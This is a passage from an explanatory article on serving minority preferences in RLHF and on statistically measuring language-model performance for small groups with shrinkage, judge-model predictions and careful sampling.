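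MaxMin-RLHF, a worst-group method, trains a separate reward model for each group and then trains the language model to raise the average reward of the group where it is lowest. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) reports that, with two groups, the minority needed to supply about 20% of the data before this method gave both groups similar results. With less data, the minority's reward model was too inaccurate for raising its reward to help.

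Their alternative uses partial pooling. One layer of the reward model learns features, such as whether an answer is correct or concise, from everyone's comparisons. Each group then gets its own weights on those features. The model can therefore rank the same answers differently for a group that cares about tone and a group that cares about length, without relearning those features for each group.

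They tested it with simulated preferences on two tasks, writing film reviews and solving math problems. For reviews, both groups liked short ones, and the minority mainly wanted positive ones. For math, the majority mainly wanted brief solutions, while the minority wanted long ones that explain each step. The table gives the minority's average satisfaction with the trained model's answers. That average would have been 0.81 for reviews and 0.42 for math with perfect knowledge of both groups' preferences.

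| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: separate rewards | Reviews: shared features | Math: separate rewards | Math: shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

This is better evidence about the effect of group size than either earlier study gives, because the minority's share changed while its tastes stayed the same. With separate rewards, the minority became steadily less satisfied with the reviews as its share shrank. Sharing features helped most when the minority was rare. On the math problems, where the groups wanted nearly opposite things, separate rewards did better than shared features once the minority's share reached 15%. Shrinkage follows the same pattern for unusual groups. However, the researchers built a common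 preference into both tasks, and real groups may have less in common.

Personalization trains a model to give different people different answers, based on a profile, past conversations or a few stated preferences. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) changed a common training method that reinforces answers scoring above the average of a batch. They instead compared each answer with the past average for users with similar tastes, so that answers for a hard-to-please group would not always count as bad. The model's accuracy at predicting which of four films a user would watch next rose from 63.8% to 65.8%.

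A model can also ask users what they want. In an article by the Oxford Internet Institute, Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the work on PRISM, gives the example of planning a wedding. Weddings differ from person to person, so a good assistant would ask a follow-up question before making a plan. Asking works even for someone whose group supplied no training data, as long as the model can produce the answer that person wants.

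### Should the minority get its answer?

The case for overruling a minority is strongest when its choices are mistakes. If 80% of raters pick the correct solution to a math problem and 20% misread it, a model that gives answers in those proportions will be wrong 20% of the time. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in their dataset, and that much of this disagreement is probably random error. When it is, always giving the top-scoring answer works like a majority vote and removes the error. A minority preference can also harm other people, as when some users want a model to help them harass someone.

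Representing opinions in proportion makes more sense for questions with no correct answer. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce inequality, in which 55% favor a higher minimum wage and the rest split between three other policies. A model that names the minimum wage 99% of the time would give millions of users a false impression of agreement. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that rules favoring widely held opinions can be manipulated. With β at 0.01, a group that raised its share of the ratings from 49% to 51% would raise its answer's share of the output from 2% to 98%. Under a proportional rule, its answer's share would rise by two percentage points. The paper's method lets a developer choose a compromise between proportional output and always giving the answer that beats every other in pairwise votes.

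But a random draw is an odd way to represent opinions, since each user sees only one answer. On a political question, it would usually be better to describe all the main views and roughly how common each is than to give one user in five only the minority's view.

Gârbacea argues for recovering individual preferences wherever possible, because this helps people with unusual tastes without making anyone else worse off. That is true of tone, length and technical detail, but less clearly so of political or moral views. On those topics, a model that learns what each user wants to hear could reinforce false beliefs or manipulate people, and it would have to store sensitive information about them. Critics also worry that nobody could audit a system that behaves differently for everyone. Gârbacea accepts much of this criticism and proposes personalizing style freely, personalizing sensitive topics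 only with safeguards, and keeping factual accuracy and safety the same for everyone.

I think that division is about right, but applying it requires knowing why people disagree, which a single set of ratings doesn't show. Developers could learn more by having some raters repeat the same comparison a few weeks later. If most of the people who chose B now choose A, the original split was largely noise. If they choose B again, the preference is real, and averaging it away is a decision about whom the model should serve.

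## Testing a model on groups with few test cases

A developer planning a test has to decide how precisely to measure each group. For a random sample of n cases, the usual 95% margin of error on an accuracy of p is 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n), and rearranging gives

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

If a model is right about 80% of the time, measuring its accuracy on a group to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 cases from that group. If the group makes up 1% of users, a random test set would need about 24,600 cases to include that many.

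| Margin of error | Cases from the group | Random cases if the group's share is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | 6,200 |
| 5 points | 246 | 24,600 |
| 2.5 points | 984 | 98,400 |

Oversampling the group leaves the developer with far fewer answers to grade. For example, the developer could draw 246 cases from the group and 1,000 from everyone else, then calculate overall accuracy as 0.01 × the group's accuracy + 0.99 × everyone else's. If nobody has recorded who belongs to the group, the developer may still have to ask 24,600 users whether they do, but has to grade only 1,246 answers.

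Comparing two groups takes more test cases per group than measuring one group alone. If two groups have 246 test cases each, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 7 points, and reducing it to 5 points takes 492 cases in each group.

Groups also shrink quickly when they are defined by several characteristics. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), Herlihy, Truong and colleagues drew a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. It had 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only six of those were Hispanic. Eight of the 32 combinations of sex, age and race had fewer than ten patients. Evaluators often leave such groups out or merge them into an "other" category.

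The margin formula assumes that the cases are independent. Herlihy and colleagues also studied 4,282 recordings for testing speech recognition, but these came from only 105 speakers, and a system that misunderstands someone once will probably do so again. A standard correction is

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of cases per person and r the correlation between two results from the same person. With 41 recordings per speaker and a correlation of 0.2, the 4,282 recordings are worth about 476 independent ones. When Herlihy and colleagues treated the recordings as independent, they found that race and gender together had an effect beyond their separate effects. When they averaged each speaker's results first, the evidence for this extra effect disappeared.

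Tests of language models often repeat each question several times. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, also says analyses that ignore this repetition can overestimate or underestimate what a model can do.

### Three ways to sum up the groups

Suppose a test has 900 cases from one group, 80 from a second and 20 from a third, and the model gets 95%, 80% and 60% of them right.

| Summary | Score | Margin of error |
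|---|---|---|
| Average over cases | 93.1% | 1.5 points |
| Average over groups | 78.3% | 7.7 points |
| Lowest group | 60% | 21 points |

The average over cases estimates how often the model is right for a typical user, if the test has the same mix of people as real use. The average over groups gives the 20 cases as much weight as the 900, so about 85% of its variance comes from the smallest group. It also depends on the choice of groups. Splitting the first group into two, each with 95% accuracy, would raise this average to 82.5% without any change in the model.

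An evaluator can choose other weights. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) weights each subject by how often people are expected to use the model for it, and allows those weights to be uncertain. *DEPART* (2026), which compares language models across languages, reports the mean, measures of inequality, and the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages.

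Unlike the averages, the lowest score tends to be too low, because the group that looks worst may just have been unlucky, as in worst-group training. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time for each of 20 groups, and the test has 25 cases from each. Each group's score is unbiased, but the lowest of the 20 will average about 64%, and the gap between the highest and lowest will average about 29 points, even though the true gap is zero. With 250 cases per group, the lowest score will average about 75%. A developer could therefore seem to improve the model's performance on its worst group just by collecting more test data.

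Searching for badly served groups makes this bias worse. In *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining*, Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2025) describe a search that tries every way of dividing patients in two by one characteristic, such as age above or below 62. It keeps the division with the largest difference in model performance between the two groups, relative to the noise in that difference, then repeats the process within each group. They warn that scores for the resulting groups are likely to be biased if calculated from the same data used in the search. The remedy is to find the groups in one part of the data and score them in another.

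A hospital study shows how much a ranking can depend on noise. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, looked for patients whose risk of death two models predicted differently. The study's index combined the size of the disagreement in each group with the group's death rate. Among 158 groups chosen in advance, heart patients aged 80 or over had the highest value, 0.307, but there were too few of them to support a firm conclusion. Only heart patients as a whole, at 0.193, had both a statistically clear result and an adequate sample. In simulations, the method flagged very small groups too often.

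### Shrinkage in model evaluation

Since 2021, researchers have adapted small-area estimation to these tests. The methods differ mainly in what they assume about how groups resemble each other.

In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) model the scores that a medical classifier gives to patients. Suppose a hospital flags everyone whose risk score is above 0.5, and the test includes 20 healthy members of a group. There will probably be zero or one false alarms, so the measured rate will be 0% or 5%. But if the 20 scores have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and the scores are normally distributed, about 2.3% of healthy members should score above 0.5. The method estimates such distributions for all groups together, so the estimate for a small group also uses data from other patients of the same age, sex or race.

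In simulated data on heart disease, this method gave more accurate estimates than direct estimates, which use only each group's own data, especially for the smallest groups. But when combinations of characteristics mattered, a model that ignored them did much worse than the direct estimates. Miller and colleagues recommend checking how well the model predicts held-out scores in each group, and using the direct estimate if a simple curve fitted to that group's scores predicts them better.

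Herlihy and colleagues instead model the performance measure itself, so their method also works for systems that produce no risk score. It chooses a prediction for each group that minimizes

sum over groups of (direct estimate − prediction)² / d + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the effects)

where d is the direct estimate's sampling variance and λ sets the strength of the shrinkage. There is an effect for each age, sex and race, and another for each combination of the three. On the diabetes data, this was much more accurate than the direct estimates and the method of Miller and colleagues, and its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the usual ones while containing the truth about as often as they should. A basic James–Stein formula did nearly as well on accuracy, so the extra structure was not the main source of the improvement.

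SureMap, which Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) introduced in a paper of the same name, assumes that a group's error rate is a sum of normally distributed effects:

error rate = shared level + age effect + sex effect + effect of the combination

It has to decide how much to shrink each kind of effect without knowing the true error rates. For this it uses another result of Charles Stein's, a formula that estimates an estimate's error from the data. For a single weight w on the direct estimate, and a prediction fixed in advance, the formula is

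estimated squared error = (1 − w)² × (direct estimate − prediction)² − d + 2 × w × d

averaged over the groups. The first term rises as the estimates move away from the data, and the last rises as they follow the noise in it. In the earlier pass-rate example, d was 0.012 and the average squared distance from the prediction was 0.016. The formula gives 0.012 for w = 1, 0.004 for w = 0, and its lowest value, 0.003, for w = 0.25. That is the same weight as before, and nobody had to supply a true pass rate.

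SureMap can also use results from other organizations that test the same model. These organizations need to share only each group's average and sample size. Khodak and colleagues trained an income classifier on Californians and tested it in 49 other states and Puerto Rico. Compared with the direct estimates, using all the places together typically halved the error, but increased it in two places. SureMap lost its advantage over competing methods when a few cases had very large errors, because it assumes that errors are normally distributed.

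In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024), Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues used the Fay–Herriot weights to combine each topic's direct estimate of a language model's performance with a regression estimate. They tested this on four small models by repeatedly drawing samples from benchmarks and comparing the estimates with results on the full data. On multiple-choice questions, the combined estimates had on average 30% less squared error than the direct ones and 20% less than the regression alone. Their confidence intervals were about 20% narrower and usually contained the true value at least 90% of the time, slightly less often than the intended 95%.

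The combined estimate was not always more accurate than the direct estimate. On a set of text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, where most groups are large, its mean squared error was 0.0016, compared with 0.0010 for the direct estimate. The regression alone had an error of 0.0195, so the weights kept most of the regression's error out of the combined estimate.

The regression's inputs included the topic of each group of questions, but this hardly improved its predictions. Its predictions depended mainly on which language model was answering and how confident that model was, so it had little information for predicting a failure on one particular topic.

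HiBayES, by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at AISI, applies partial pooling at several levels at once, such as repeated answers within questions and questions within subjects. It assumes that a regression with effects at each level describes the results well. The developers intend it for tests with very little data, including fewer than 20 results per evaluation, and supply software and worked examples. A wrong assumption is hard to detect with so little data, so the choice of model deserves the most care in these small tests.

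### Adding cheap predictions

Testing one language model on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, can cost more than $9,000. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker therefore grade only a random sample of cases but use a cheap prediction for every case. The prediction might be a score from another language model or the fraction of older models that answered the question correctly.

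Suppose a service has 1,000 conversations on some topic. A judge model rates 75% of them as successful. People grade a random 50 and find that 70% succeeded, while the judge's figure for the same 50 is 78%. The judge is too generous by 8 points, so the prediction-powered estimate is 75 − 8, or 67%. The same calculation in another form is

estimate = people's average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all cases − judge's average on the sample)

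With λ = 1, this is 70 + (75 − 78), or 67% again. The sample happened to contain slightly easier conversations than the rest, and the formula corrects for that.

A bad judge can make the estimate worse. If the judge's ratings and people's grades have the same variance, the correction with λ = 1 reduces the noise only when their correlation is above 0.5. Estimating λ from the sample solves this, because a useless judge then gets a value near zero. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns that many evaluations still compute their statistics from a judge's scores without using human grades to correct them.

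Kawano, Li and Parker then smooth these estimates across groups with a Fay–Herriot model. This step uses the predictions a second time, because the model shrinks each group's estimate toward a value that depends partly on the group's average prediction. Another version also shrinks the estimates for related groups toward each other.

They tested this on 9,324 questions of 34 types from five benchmarks. They already had every answer from phi-4, a Microsoft language model, so they could compare the estimates with its true accuracy. Each trial used the grades for 10% of the questions, about 27 per type. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, as each part of the method is added.

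| Method | Predictions from a small math model | From a small general model | From the success rate of older models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Pooling across types alone | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Plus a prediction for each question | 7.8 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| Plus the average prediction for each type | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Plus shared effects within each benchmark | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

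Pooling alone barely helped, probably because the types differ so much in difficulty that the overall average is a poor guess for any one of them. If their true accuracies typically differ from that average by 25 points, the model gives a weight of about 0.90 to a direct estimate with an error of 8.2 points, and pooling reduces the error by only 5%. The success rate of about 2,200 older models is a much better guess. With it, the full method was almost as accurate as direct estimates from twice as many grades, which had an error of 5.6 points.

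The two small models predicted single answers about equally well, but the general one was much more useful for predicting the averages. The math model did well on math and badly on following instructions, so its averages were misleading in different ways on different benchmarks. A developer choosing a judge should therefore check both how well it grades single answers and how well it ranks groups.

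The second test treated ratings from PRISM, the dataset of people scoring live conversations, as if they came from one deployed service. It divided the 68,371 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 100, into 63 groups, one for each combination of 21 language models and three kinds of conversation. A small model, GPT-5 nano, predicted every rating for about six dollars in total. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.40 with single ratings, but 0.93 with the groups' averages.

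With 10% of the ratings, the typical error was 2.5 points for the direct estimates and 1.5 for the best smoothed ones. In the quarter of the groups with the least precise direct estimates, the average width of the 95% intervals fell from 15 points to 7. Adding predictions without smoothing reduced it only to 12. These groups also had the lowest satisfaction, so a developer would most want precise estimates for them.

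### Choosing a method without the truth

In a real evaluation, nobody knows the true averages, so a developer has to choose between such methods using the graded sample. Kawano, Li and Parker start from Dong and Li's cross-validation, which fits each method to part of every group's data and compares its estimates with the rest. Every comparison on PRISM was inconclusive under Dong and Li's cautious rule.

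The difficulty is that all parts of a sample share its luck. If the sample happens to contain unusually happy users, then so do the held-out parts, and the direct estimate looks more accurate than it is. The remaining bias in a method's score is about

d − 2 × c

where c is the covariance between the method's estimate and the direct one. For the direct estimate itself, c equals d, so its score is too low by d. For a fixed guess that ignores the sample, c is zero and the score is too high by d. The new procedure estimates this bias and subtracts it.

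The next table compares four ways of choosing between seven candidate estimates for PRISM, all with the same number of ratings.

| Way of choosing | True error of the chosen estimate (points) | Reported error ÷ true error |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected cross-validation | 1.54 | 1.07 |
| Uncorrected cross-validation | 1.53 | 4.00 |
| Half of the ratings held out | 1.56 | 2.59 |
| A fifth of the ratings held out | 1.68 | 3.54 |

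The correction did not lead to better choices than ordinary cross-validation, but it also gives the developer a rough measure of how accurate the chosen estimate is, whereas the other methods greatly overstate its error. This holds on average over 100 samples, but the measure can still be wrong for a single sample. In the sample that the paper works through, the procedure put the error of the best method at 1.09 points, although that method's typical error was 1.53.

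### Why the graded cases should be random

All of this relies on a probability sample, in which every case has a known chance of selection above zero. Companies often grade the conversations that users complain about or that a filter flags. These conversations are useful for finding problems but not for estimating how common the problems are.

To show the effect, Kawano and colleagues drew samples from PRISM in which an answer the user had rejected was about twice as likely to appear as one the user had chosen. Users rated chosen answers 81.7 on average and rejected ones 54.1, so the samples underestimated satisfaction. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

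The selection was mild by Meng's measure. When the sample contained 5% of the ratings, the correlation between a rating and its chance of being in the sample was only about 0.03. By Meng's formula, a correlation that size gives a bias of about an eighth of a standard deviation. By a rough calculation, an ordinary 95% interval would then contain the true value about 85% of the time with 54 ratings per group, but only about 54% of the time with 216.

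Adding the judge's predictions would not have fixed this, because its scores for chosen and rejected answers differed by about 5 points, compared with 28 for the users' own ratings. The judge's scores barely reflected the difference that determined which ratings were in the sample.

A benchmark's developer controls which questions are selected and can draw them at random from each group. Some researchers instead use older models' results to pick a small set of especially informative questions. Kawano and colleagues cite a comparison in which none of these methods consistently beat a random subset once the tested model was more accurate than the models used to choose the questions, as new models usually are.

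### Should a shrunken score certify a group?

Suppose a hospital will use a model for a group of patients only if its accuracy for them is at least 70%. The regression predicts 85% accuracy for the group, and its predictions are typically off by 6 percentage points. The test includes 25 patients from the group.

The case for shrinkage is that direct estimates from 25 patients raise many false alarms. If the true accuracy is 80%, the direct estimate will fall below 70% about 11% of the time. With 100 such groups, the hospital would wrongly reject the model for about 11 of them and perhaps deny those patients a useful tool. If it used shrunken estimates, it would almost never make this mistake. Shrinkage also lets evaluators publish a figure for groups they would otherwise leave out.

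But suppose the model fails this group in a way that it fails no other, and its true accuracy is 55%. The sampling variance is 0.55 × 0.45 / 25, or about 0.0099, and the weight on the group's own data is about 0.27. The shrunken estimate is then 77% on average:

0.27 × 55% + 0.73 × 85% ≈ 77%

It would pass the group more than 99% of the time, compared with about 6% for the direct estimate. Khodak and colleagues warn that shrinkage biases results toward smaller differences between groups and could make a model look fairer than it is. In the speech-recognition data, Herlihy and colleagues' method moved the highest error rate, for Black men, and the lowest, for White women, toward the average.

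Khodak and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to also look at confidence intervals. This helps with ordinary noise, but an interval from the same model can fail in the same way. In the example, the 95% interval would typically run from about 67% to 87% and exclude the true 55%. Good coverage in published tests doesn't rule this out, because those tests usually average coverage over groups. If the intervals for one of 34 groups never contained the true value, and those for the other groups contained it 95% of the time, average coverage would still be 92%.

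Wrongly accepting a model is also harder to correct than wrongly rejecting one. After a rejection, a hospital can test more patients and change its mind, but after an acceptance it may have no reason to look again. Certification should therefore require evidence from the group's own data that the model is good enough, even if this means postponing the decision.

Showing that a model meets the 70% requirement need not take many cases. If the model is right for 21 of 25 patients, the Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a range of 65% to 94%, which is not enough to show that it meets the requirement. If it is right for 43 of 50, the range is 74% to 93%, which is enough. As Herlihy and colleagues note about their diabetes data, an inconclusive result does not show that groups are treated equally.

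As in the drug trials, shrunken scores remain the better guide for choosing which groups to investigate.

### Reporting three numbers

An evaluator can combine the two estimates in a weighted average. In the next example, the prediction is again 85% for every group, and the weight on a group's own data is about n / (n + 35), where n is the number of test cases in the group.

| Group | Cases | Direct estimate | Shrunken estimate |
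|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60% | 79% |
| B | 400 | 79% | 79% |
| C | 400 | 60% | 62% |

Someone who saw only the shrunken estimates would treat A and B alike, although the evaluator has measured B well and knows very little about A. The direct estimates alone would make A look as bad as C. Together, all three numbers show that the model clearly fails C and that A needs more testing. If the shrinkage model is right, about one group in 20 would be as far from its prediction as A because of chance and ordinary differences.

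Publishing all three also lets readers with other assumptions compute their own shrunken estimates. This takes almost no extra work, since anyone who computes a shrunken estimate already has the other two. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether language models help beginners with five biology tasks, fitted some statistical models that treated the tasks separately and others that pooled them.

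Reporting more numbers may also confuse people, or let a company advertise whichever estimate looks better. An evaluator can limit this by deciding before the test which estimate to use for each question. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* leaves open whether people would take uncertainty into account even if evaluators reported it well.

The sample size also shows where to add test cases next. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) automates this choice by ending tests on questions where a model behaves consistently and focusing on those where its results vary. To apply such a rule to groups of people, an evaluator would need to set a minimum number of cases for each group, because a model that is right 60% of the time will get its first five answers right about 8% of the time.
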